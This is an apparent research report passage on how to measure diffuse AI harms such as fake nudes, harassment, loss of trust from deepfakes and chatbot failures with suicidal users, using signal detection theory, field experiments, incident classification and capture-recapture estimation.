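| Cases per 1,000 pupils a year | Country with a block | Country without a block | Estimated effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes | 20 before, 12 after | 20 before, 22 after | 10 fewer |
| All harassment | 200 before, 203 after | 200 before, 208 after | 5 fewer |

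Harassment rose in both countries, but it rose less in the one with the block. The block prevented ten cases of fake nudes but only five cases of harassment overall, possibly because half of the perpetrators found another way to harass their victims. Judging what AI adds therefore requires counting all harassment, which a study of fake images alone would not do. The method assumes that harassment would have followed the same trend in both countries without the block.

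Researchers have partly tried comparing abuse before and after AI tools are restricted. For example, AI Forensics measured Grok's output before and after X restricted it, but not how much abuse people received. Apple's and Google's action against nudify apps in October 2026 was another opportunity for a before-and-after comparison, but this requires a survey of pupils from before the change.

### Checking the abuse itself

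Researchers could also take a random sample of abusive content and check how much of it was AI-generated. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, describes a suitable system. It is similar to the stratified sample suggested earlier for X, but it samples views and uses a language model for the labelling. The same sample can be broken down in many ways, so a platform could add a label for AI generation. No major platform appears to publish the share of harassment that is AI-generated.

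Using a detector would work better for images than for text, since a six-word insult gives it almost nothing to analyze. It would also measure how much abuse involved AI, rather than how much abuse AI added. Suppose AI made 30 of every 100 abusive images. If half of the people responsible would otherwise have abused their victims in some other way, AI added only 15 cases.

An experiment could measure that addition. Instagram's 2021 survey included a "holdout" group of users who had not received the well-being team's recent changes, large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point from everyone else. A company launching an AI image editor could delay it for a random group of users. Because the harm falls mostly on people other than the editor's users, the company would need to compare how much abuse each group sends, not how much it receives. Counting senders as well as messages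 would help to separate lower effort from greater volume. Some people in the delayed group would use a rival's editor, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more tool, which may be much less than the effect of AI as a whole.

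## Can a loss of trust be measured and traced to AI?

A loss of trust is harder to measure than harassment. Researchers can ask people who were harassed about what happened, but a loss of trust may not leave anyone feeling wronged. People can also lose one kind of trust without losing others.

| What people trust | Example of a loss | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| News | A reader stops believing a newspaper that is usually right | Trust in named outlets, visits, subscriptions |
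| Images and recordings | A viewer takes a genuine photograph of a flood for AI | Judgements of real and fake pictures |
| Institutions | A citizen assumes that courts can't tell real video evidence from fake | Confidence in named institutions, willingness to rely on them |
| Other people online | A buyer suspects that a chatbot wrote a stranger's message | Suspicion in reviews and replies, willingness to deal with strangers |

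Most of the experiments concern news and images. What people write about each other is one source of evidence on trust in other people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies suspicion of AI authorship in Amazon reviews, where readers usually can't reliably check who wrote a book. It cites earlier research showing that people penalise AI-written text when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI content. Human authors can then come under suspicion too.

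### When is less trust a harm?

A loss of trust probably benefits someone who stops believing videos of celebrities recommending investments, but it can endanger someone who ignores a genuine flood warning. Disbelief in something true can be dangerous on a larger scale too. In Gabon in 2019, a claim that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt an attempted coup.

A survey that asks only how much people trust what they see can't separate warranted caution from disbelief in true things. Signal detection theory can, if people judge a mixture of real and fake items. It treats the viewer as a classifier, with a sensitivity (the share of fakes they call fake) and a false positive rate (the share of real items they call fake). From these it calculates two scores:

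*discrimination: d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)*

*response bias: c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]*

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher *d′* means the viewer is better at telling real from fake. The viewer leans towards answering "fake" when *c* is negative and "real" when it is positive.

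In this invented example, a viewer sees 1,000 pictures online, of which 50 are fake.

| | Fakes called fake | Real pictures called fake | *d′* | *c* | Fakes caught | Real pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 | 30 | 190 |
| After a warning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 40 | 380 |
| After useful training | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 40 | 190 |

The warning helps the viewer catch ten more fakes, but it also leads them to reject 190 more real pictures. It doesn't make them any better at telling real from fake. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake pictures, they would get 70% right with or without the warning, so the overall score would not show the change.

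The first row is realistic. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly judged 80% of real everyday pictures and 58% of AI-generated ones. Other tests give very different results. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) got only 54% of portraits right, barely better than guessing. Young adults in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) got about 85% right and didn't lean towards answering "real" or "AI-generated". The pictures and the participants differed between tests, so the higher score in 2026 doesn't show that people are improving.

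The last of these tests also shows that a good detector must recognize real photographs as well as fakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated portrait, but it also misclassified 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, misclassified 68% of them. A person who judged news photographs this way would rarely be fooled by a fake but would often reject real photographs.

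### Trust was falling before ChatGPT

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust in news has declined in many countries since 2015, including the UK. The decline began before realistic AI image generators became widely available in 2022. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, an annual survey covering dozens of countries, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time in 2025, the same share as in 2023 and 2024. The decline therefore paused, at least on average, while AI images were spreading.

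AI may still have had an effect, because trust might have recovered after the pandemic without it. Even if trust had fallen by five points, AI would be only one of many possible causes, along with political attacks on journalists and the growth of news on social media. AI tools also reached most countries at about the same time, so few places can serve as a comparison.

Ordinary differences between samples can also look like a trend. In American experiments that recruited from the same online platform, the share of participants who said they trusted the media was 28% in February 2021, 33% that April and 23% in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. All of them had just read or watched a report of a politician's embarrassing remarks. If the last survey had taken place a year later, researchers might have blamed the drop on ChatGPT.

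### Deepfakes may confuse more people than they fool

An early experiment used a 2018 deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. In the second half, a split screen shows the actor Jordan Peele supplying the voice. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick (2020) describes how he and Cristian Vaccari tested three cuts of the video. They randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch one, then asked whether Obama had ever used those words about Trump.

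| | 4-second clip | 26-second clip | Full video with the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 14.9% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| "I don't know" | 35.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |

The clips without the reveal left more people unsure, though they did not fool more people. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media.

The effect on trust was tiny, however. The deceptive clips raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale of trust. Multiplying the two gives an average fall of 0.015 points. Uncertainty may not have caused even that fall, because Vaccari and Chadwick randomised which clips people watched, not how unsure they felt. No group watched an ordinary video or no video, so the experiment compares a deepfake with a deepfake that was explained to viewers. Washington Post editors changed the headline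 on the researchers' summary, and Chadwick advised readers to ignore the new headline because it somewhat misrepresented the findings.

Reactions to a deepfake may also have little to do with the technology. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. The Sudanese outlet Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed the replies and found that only 10.3% of comments raised the use of AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because it clashed with their political views, a reason that would also have led them to reject a genuine recording.

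### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real recording as a deepfake. The benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. Five experiments in 2021 and 2022 tested for this benefit with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report of a real offensive or embarrassing remark by a politician or, in two of the experiments, watched a video of it. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician claimed that the story or video was fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

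When people read written reports, the two versions of the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. When people watched videos, only one of four comparisons showed a gain. The lie therefore worked much better against text, which people could make up long before AI, than against recordings.

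Claiming that a story was fake brought 0.06 standard deviations more benefit than simply denying it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after them than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

These results provide little evidence that AI had created a new way to escape blame by 2022, but they are less reassuring about 2026. The one gain against video came in the later of the two video experiments, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. It also took place just after national elections, when people may have been readier to side with their own party. Repeating the video experiments now would be more useful than another test with text, because people have since seen far more convincing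 fakes.

A survey can track part of this problem more cheaply. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels for AI content, asks people how easily someone could convince others that a real photograph or video was AI-generated. The answers measure what people expect of others, so they could show rising concern about the liar's dividend even if no politician had gained by dismissing real evidence as fake.

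### Less trust, more reading

A field experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, measured what readers did as well as what they said. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, who took a short quiz in February and March 2025. Half saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which were AI-generated. The others saw similar pairs of real pictures and were asked where the photographs were taken. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28% of answers correct compared with 88% in the other quiz.

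| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in news outlets and social media platforms | Down about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site, first three days | Up 2.5% |
| Subscribers who stayed for five months | Up 1.1 percentage points |

A change of 0.31 standard deviations would move an average person from the middle of the range to about the 62nd percentile, whereas a fall of 0.05 would move them only to the 48th. (In the first version of the paper, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) gave the fall in trust as 0.1. The difference seems to come from how they combined the ratings of different outlets.)

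The quiz lowered trust in the newspaper, yet people used it more. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but affects trustworthy sources less. Readers then rely more on those sources even though they trust them slightly less. The ratings fit this model. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by less than 1% from 2.91, while trust in X fell by about 12% from 0.25.

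The rise in visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and it faded within weeks. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer, and the cancellation rate over five months fell by about a third. But the people studied were mostly loyal customers of one newspaper, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who have no outlet they trust, who may give up on news.

A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern or trust. It was large enough to detect a lasting rise in concern as big as the original one, but too small to rule out a fall in trust of 0.05 standard deviations. It could barely have detected a change in trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung, because nearly everyone gave the newspaper the top score. By October 2025 the team had completed a second experiment with about 100,000 of the newspaper's subscribers,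 according to the registration for *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025).

Adena and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI-generated picture, with or without a label stating the source. In each group, between 36.5% and 39.3% signed up for the outlet's newsletter, so neither the AI picture nor the label made a clear difference to sign-ups.

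People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they did not randomise what people believed. Someone who already distrusts an outlet may be quicker to assume that its pictures are fake. Participants also answered the question about the picture after deciding whether to sign up, so some may have been justifying their choice.

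Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, almost the same share as for the AI picture without a label (45.8%). This suggests that most people couldn't tell whether the picture they saw was AI-generated. Participants had to answer "yes" or "no", so about 50% would have said "yes" if all of them had guessed. The 47.2% therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the public disbelieves news photographs.

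### Do warnings about AI do the damage?

The quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung lowered trust without deceiving anyone, by showing people how hard it is to recognise AI images, as many news stories also do. This supports the objection that warnings about fakes may reduce trust more than the fakes themselves do.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Echoes of Doubt*. They randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art, then asked them to judge true and false news items. The videos made people more likely to call news false, but no better at telling true from false. This is the pattern in the "after a warning" row of the earlier example.

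Tulin and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar findings, in which general warnings about misinformation made people doubt true stories as well as false ones. In some of those studies, people still became better at telling the two apart because their belief in false stories fell more than their belief in true ones.

Teaching people what to look for seems to work better than only warning them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a training session with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The real images had flaws such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that not every flaw is a sign of AI. The analysts' *d′* rose by 0.36, while *c* moved only 0.12 towards "AI", a shift that could be due to chance. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, showing people a few examples raised their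 accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI-generated images and from 78% to 82% on real ones. But intelligence analysts have professional reasons to pay attention, and what they learn may be less useful for spotting images from newer generators.

A bare warning can still be worthwhile when fakes are common or very harmful. In the earlier example, the warned viewer catches an extra 20% of the fakes and rejects an extra 20% of the real pictures. If believing a fake and rejecting a real picture were equally bad, the warning would help only when more than half of the pictures were fake. If believing a fake were ten times as bad, the warning would help when more than about 9% were fake. A warning to bank staff about cloned voices could easily pass this test, but a warning to the public about all news photographs probably wouldn't.

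The objection also makes it harder to trace the loss of trust to AI. If people distrust photographs because of news stories about AI, AI has still contributed to the loss, since the stories would make little sense without it. But removing fakes from social media would not restore that trust. More careful reporting might, particularly if reporters also told people how rarely they are likely to see a fake. The evidence so far shows that warnings can lower trust briefly, but it does not show whether they have done more damage than the fakes, because nobody has compared the two over months in the same population.

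### What a better monitoring study would need

Following the same people over time would remove differences between samples, such as those in the American surveys, and would require fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 standard deviations between two surveys, each survey needs about 6,300 people if the second uses a new sample. If the same people answer both, and their answers have a correlation of 0.7, about 1,900 are enough. The study would have to start with more because some would drop out.

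Each person would judge both real and fake items, so that researchers could calculate discrimination (how well people tell real from fake) and response bias (how far they lean toward one answer). *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of legal evidence, uses a format that would work here. Each participant saw ten authentic and ten synthetic images, answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence. Participants chose "unsure" only 5.4% of the time, but the option still helps distinguish some doubt from guessing.

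The fakes would have to change as the technology improves. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target". If researchers replaced every picture each year, they couldn't tell whether people had become worse at spotting fakes or the fakes had become better. Keeping some old pictures would solve this, as long as nobody saw the same picture twice. News items should include true events that people have reason to doubt, because a general question about trust would not reveal disbelief in a real massacre or a genuine recording of a politician.

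The detection test could itself make participants suspicious. Tulin and colleagues note that asking someone to judge whether a statement is accurate may have this effect. The survey should therefore ask about trust before it mentions AI, and a randomly chosen part of the panel should never take the detection test. If trust fell only among those who took the test, the test would be the cause.

Exposure to AI content is the hardest part to measure. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* asks people how often they encounter AI, but people can't count AI pictures they don't recognise. Volunteers could instead install software that records a sample of what appears on their screens, and researchers could check the sample for AI content. Detection software would make mistakes, and the people willing to install a recorder may be unusually trusting. Visits, subscriptions and responses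 to genuine public warnings would show whether a change in opinion affects what people do. Survey answers alone would have suggested that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung was losing out.

Even this would not show that AI caused a change, because people who see a lot of AI content may differ in other ways from those who don't. To test for a causal effect, the same software could hide suspected AI pictures from a random half of the panel for several months. If trust in real photographs then rose in that half relative to the other, seeing AI pictures had been lowering it. The comparison would not measure any trust people lose from hearing about AI, since both halves would still see the same warnings.

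## How can several weak sources be combined into one estimate?

None of the methods described so far gives, by itself, a reliable total for a diffuse harm, but researchers can combine their results in two main ways. One is to multiply figures from several sources, as Mengesha and colleagues did to estimate the number of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. The other, capture-recapture, compares overlapping lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them.

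### A question, four tiers and five classes

Mengesha and colleagues begin by writing a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. In their self-harm example, the subject is people in the United States, and the opportunity is seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

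The exposure estimate depends heavily on how the opportunity is worded. An earlier version of the paper, *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (May 2026), defined the opportunity as using a chatbot for emotional support of any kind. It put exposure in 2025 at 88 million people, while the later version put it at 12 million conversations.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and to grade the evidence for each.

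| Tier | Evidence | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct figure from an authoritative source | Companies must report the harm, as with self-driving car crashes |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources and proxy measures | No single source is complete |
| 3 | Experts' judgement of the plausible range | No figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | No estimate | Experts disagree, or the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom |

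Incident databases can give a lower bound on harm but not on exposure, because no database records all the uses in which nothing went wrong.

The two trends together then determine the class.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is unclear, the question is unclassifiable. The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per use falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting harms into phases instead, such as "rare" and "endemic", which also show how common a harm has become.

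### From weekly users to 4 million harmful conversations

The self-harm estimate multiplies four inputs: the number of people who use chatbots each week, the share of them in the United States, OpenAI's 0.15% rate of explicit suicidal signs, and the share of undesired replies in its tests. The annual totals must add up many weekly figures, because they exceed 0.15% of the entire US population, which is about half a million people. In the table below, the second row is the published exposure divided by 52 weeks, and the first row is the second divided by 0.15%.

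| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chatbot users in the US (implied average) | 51 million | 154 million |
| Users with signs of suicidal intent each week (0.15%) | 77,000 | 231,000 |
| Exposure: conversations in a year | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% |
| Harm: conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Harm grew by two-thirds while exposure tripled. The harmful share in 2025 was therefore 0.56 times the share in 2024, a fall of 44%. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but is right that the share fell.)

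These figures are not numbers of people, because someone who showed signs of suicidal intent in ten different weeks would be counted ten times. The calculation also implies 154 million weekly users, nearly half the US population. That looks high for an average week in 2025 unless people who use several chatbots are counted more than once.

### The databases pointed the other way

The May version of the paper used incident databases to estimate the trend in harm, and classed the problem as escalating. The number of matching incidents found by software rose from 2 in 2024 to 17 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from 8 to 55 in the OECD's monitor. Estimated exposure rose by only about 40%, so harm per use appeared to have increased several times over.

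Mengesha and colleagues had low confidence in this trend, partly because people may have been less aware of the problem in 2024. When the team later removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's matches for 2025, the rest covered only four people.

The class for self-driving cars was more stable. It stayed "mitigating" even though the later version raised the estimated growth in miles driven from about double to 3.3 times. Both versions took their count of harm from mandatory reports.

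### What does 58.6% mean?

For the self-harm question, the later version gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%. This weight comes from a simulation in which each of the four totals (harm and exposure in each year) has a central estimate and an error factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of being between half and double the estimate. The simulation draws random values for the four totals many times and classifies each draw.

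The paper's formulas give almost the same answer, 59%, if the error factors are 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure and changes of less than about 5% count as flat. On these assumptions, 82% of the draws are mitigating and 14% are escalating. Because the draws disagree about the direction of harm per use, the model keeps only the difference between the two shares, about 69 points when calculated from unrounded figures, and moves the other 31 to unclassifiable. It then divides the 69 points between mitigating and escalating in proportion to their shares of the draws, which gives 59% for mitigating and 10% for escalating.

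On the same assumptions, the probability that the harmful share fell is about 84%, not 58.6%. For self-driving cars, incidents per million miles fell by 43%, almost the same as the fall for chatbots, but mitigating received a higher weight, 91%, because the error factor for harm was only 1.1.

The simulation also wrongly draws harm and exposure independently. In the self-harm example, harm is exposure multiplied by the share of undesired replies, so if exposure is 50% too high, harm is 50% too high as well. These errors should cancel out when one is divided by the other. Letting them cancel, while keeping the same overall error in harm, raises the weight for mitigating from 59% to about 80%.

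### Everything depends on one input

For the same reason, the number of users, the US share and the 0.15% rate don't affect the estimated fall in harm per use. Each changes harm and exposure by the same proportion. Only the fourth input, the share of undesired replies, can change the result from mitigating to escalating.

| Changed assumption | Harm in 2024 | Harm in 2025 | Harmful share | Class |
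|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 4 million | 60% to 33% | Mitigating |
| 0.3% of users show suicidal intent, not 0.15% | 4.8 million | 8 million | 60% to 33% | Mitigating |
| The harmful share was 33% in both years | 1.3 million | 4 million | No change | Unclassifiable |
| The harmful share was 30% in 2024 | 1.2 million | 4 million | 30% to 33% | Escalating |

The last row is close to the borderline. With the same error factors as before, the simulation would give unclassifiable a weight of 86%.

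The harmful share in 2024 could have been 30%. OpenAI chose its test conversations for their difficulty. That choice wouldn't matter if it inflated both years' shares by the same proportion. But if the company picked conversations that an older model had handled badly, the test would exaggerate that model's failures more than a newer model's, and some of the apparent improvement would come from the choice of conversations.

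The estimate is also weak because it applies OpenAI's results to every chatbot. If half of the conversations in 2025 took place on companion apps that gave an undesired reply 90% of the time, the overall share of undesired replies would be 62%, and there would be no fall since 2024.

An undesired reply also doesn't always cause harm, since some people ignore it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* concludes that it is impossible to tell, for a single interaction, whether psychological harm would have happened without the AI. The 4 million is better read as an estimate of chatbot failures than of people harmed.

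When a trend comes from incident databases, the framework assumes instead that the share of harms reported stays roughly stable. If the databases recorded 1 in 1,000 cases in both years, their count would be far too low but would still show the right trend. Mengesha and colleagues admit that this assumption often fails when news attention shifts or reporting rules change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with a separate index of AI use, and changes in media attention and under-reporting affect that comparison. NASA has collected voluntary reports of aviation safety problems for decades, but it says they can't show total frequency or a stable trend, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

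### Why the fraud and cyberattack cases failed

The framework could not classify AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. The main source was the annual breach report from Verizon, a telecoms company. Between the two years studied, breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Firm size was unknown in about 70% of the sector's cases, so the fall at large firms could easily be noise.

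None of the sources recorded whether the attackers had used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers had, which turned the question into one about cyberattacks in general. Exposure was just as hard to measure, because it would have to include failed attacks that nobody noticed.

In the fraud case, the question was how many Americans exposed to deepfake investment scams lost money. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report counts the complaints that mention AI. Applying an old estimate that about 5% of fraud victims complain would multiply both totals by 20 without changing the trend.

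The available figures on exposure to the scams came from security companies and measured other things, such as attempts to deceive call centres with deepfakes. Losses per exposure would have fallen by more than 60% if exposure had grown fourfold, but risen by about a quarter if it had grown by a fifth. The team thought "mitigating" was more likely than not the right classification, but left the question unclassified. That seems right, since we can't tell from the evidence whether exposure or losses grew faster.

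### Estimating the cases that every list missed

Ecologists developed capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a third of the population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients, where a patient who appears on both lists is like a tagged animal in the second catch.

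In this invented example, a hotline and the police each hold a list of people in one region who have reported synthetic intimate images of themselves.

| | On the police list | Not on the police list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the hotline list** | 20 | 80 |
| **Not on the hotline list** | 40 | Unknown |

The hotline knows about 20 of the 60 police cases, or one-third. If it also knows about one-third of all cases, its 100 cases imply a total of 300:

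*total = hotline cases × police cases ÷ cases on both lists = 100 × 60 ÷ 20 = 300*

The two lists contain 140 different people, so an estimated 160 are on neither.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to killings by American police in 2015. It compared official death records with a list that The Guardian had compiled from news reports. An estimated 599 deaths were only on the newspaper's list, 36 were only in the official records and 487 were in both. This implied that about 44 more were in neither, for a total of 1,166. The newspaper's list included 93% of this estimated total and the official records included 45%.

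The estimate was fairly secure because the lists overlapped so much. Even when Feldman and colleagues assumed a strong connection between the lists, it rose only to 1,233. Lists of fake nudes would probably overlap less, because a fake nude in a private chat, unlike a killing by police, usually doesn't make the news.

### Why two news databases are not two sources

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are clearly not independent, because both draw on news coverage, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes. A widely covered case is likely to appear in several databases, and a case with no coverage will probably appear in none.

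Suppose there are 10,000 cases of a harm and 500 of them make the news. Two databases each pick up 400 of these independently, and 320 cases appear in both. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 400 × 400 ÷ 320 = 500, which is the correct number of cases in the news but misses 95% of all cases. Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing news reports with death records. They cite earlier work showing that different news-based lists of police killings contained nearly identical cases, so comparing two of those lists would have suggested that almost nothing was missing.

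### Could hotline, police and survey records be linked?

Records from a hotline and the police would be more promising, but being in one can still affect a victim's chance of being in the other. In the Netherlands, the domestic violence agency Veilig Thuis sometimes helps victims file a police complaint, according to *Stay Home, Stay Safe?*. Such referrals increase the overlap between the two sets of records, which makes the estimate too low. If victims turn to a hotline because they want to avoid the police, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) also notes that records must usually be matched perfectly to guarantee an unbiased estimate, though it proposes a method that avoids deciding whether each pair matches.

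The next table shows how each problem would affect the earlier example. The true total is 300 in every row.

| Problem | Hotline cases | Police cases | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 20 | 300 |
| The hotline refers 20 more people to the police | 100 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| Ten people who contacted the hotline decide against going to the police | 100 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
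| Researchers fail to match five people who are on both lists | 100 | 60 | 15 | 400 |

Researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, but even three may not be enough. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined English lists of people who used opiates or crack cocaine, taken from drug treatment, arrest and probation records, which together contained about 193,000 people. Four statistical models, each with different assumptions about how the lists were connected, fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. To choose between such models, researchers need to know how people move between the services. A hotline and a police force could help by recording every referral, so that researchers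 don't mistake a referred case for an independent report.

A random survey would make a better second list because it selects people regardless of whether they have reported anything. It wouldn't need names, since it could ask victims whether they had contacted the hotline. Suppose 500 victims in a country contacted the hotline last year, and a survey found 60 victims from the same year, of whom 6 had contacted it. If 10% of all victims contacted the hotline, there were 5,000 victims. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 6 people. If the survey had by chance found 3 or 10 victims who had contacted the hotline, the estimate would be 10,000 or 3,000. False answers from people who were not victims would also make the share who contacted the hotline look too small and the total too high.

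This approach suits synthetic intimate images better than most diffuse harms, because the victims are identifiable and have at least two places to report. It would be of little use for measuring a general loss of trust, which has no list of cases. Even for images, it can't count victims who don't know the pictures exist.

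## How should the estimates guide safety priorities?

To decide what to prioritize, a regulator, funder or company needs five numbers besides how many people a harm affects: how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how much of it AI added, how much a given measure would prevent, and what the measure costs.

*burden = people affected × severity × duration*

*burden prevented per dollar = burden × share AI added × share prevented ÷ cost*

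Severity is a weight from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as bad as being dead). The invented example below compares a rare, severe harm with a common, mild one. Brackets show plausible ranges.

| | Sexual extortion with fake images | Upset after AI-written abuse |
|---|---|---|
| People affected in a year | 2,000 (1,000 to 4,000) | 2 million (1 to 4 million) |
| Severity weight | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | 0.02 (0.005 to 0.05) |
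| Duration | 1 year (6 months to 2 years) | 1 week (half a week to 2 weeks) |
| Burden, in weighted years | 800 (100 to 4,800) | 770 (50 to 7,700) |
| Share that AI added | 75% | 25% |
| Share of the added burden that a measure would prevent | 10% | 40% |
| Burden prevented | 60 | 77 |
| Cost of the measure | $6 million | $1 million |
| Cost per weighted year prevented | $100,000 | $13,000 |

The two burdens are almost equal, so the ranking depends on the severity weight for the milder harm. At a weight of 0.005, the milder harm's burden is a quarter of extortion's, and at 0.05 it is more than twice as large. The two burdens are equal at about 0.021. A bigger survey would narrow the range for how many people are affected, but it would not show whether the right weight is 0.01 or 0.03.

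The lower rows can reverse the ranking again, because the next dollar may prevent more harm when spent on a smaller burden. AI adds about three times as much burden through extortion as through abusive messages, but in this example a cheap message filter prevents more harm than an expensive programme against extortion.

Trends are an even weaker guide to priorities. Mengesha and colleagues call for an urgent response to "escalating" harms and continued monitoring of "mitigating" ones, but they class harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm as "mitigating" even though the total number of these conversations grew.

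### Borrowing weights from health and crime

Health researchers already have severity weights. The Global Burden of Disease study asked tens of thousands of people which of two hypothetical patients was healthier, and calculated weights from their answers. A mild anxiety disorder has a weight of 0.03 and severe depression 0.66. On that scale, the example is a tie if a week of upset is about two-thirds as bad as a week with a mild anxiety disorder.

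The same study counts childhood bullying as a cause of depression and anxiety, so its method could in principle cover online abuse. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for synthetic intimate images. Making one would require knowing how many victims became depressed or anxious, how badly and for how long, and how many would have become so anyway.

Economists who study crime convert harm into money instead. In 2018 Britain's Home Office estimated the cost of an average crime of violence with injury at about £14,000, including the victim's physical and emotional harm. Online harassment is closer to the harms in this report, and in 2019 the Australia Institute, a think tank, estimated that it had cost Australians up to A$3.7 billion in medical costs and lost income. Counting only those costs leaves out the distress of anyone who neither saw a doctor nor missed work, which probably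 includes most pupils who find a fake nude of themselves.

Putting such different harms on one scale is open to several objections. Asking who is healthier misses part of what is wrong with a fake nude, since a victim who stays well has still been wronged. A loss of trust in genuine evidence may damage courts and elections without making anyone ill. Adding up small harms can also produce conclusions that many people reject. With the weights in the example, 156,000 people each being upset for a week counts as worse than the death of a 20-year-old who would have lived another 60 years.

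The largest recent attempt to compare AI's harms had a similar problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on one five-level scale covering ten areas of harm, from deaths to privacy. The top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global democratic collapse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to picture. They suspect this could favour security threats over gradual social change, which would put diffuse harms at a disadvantage.

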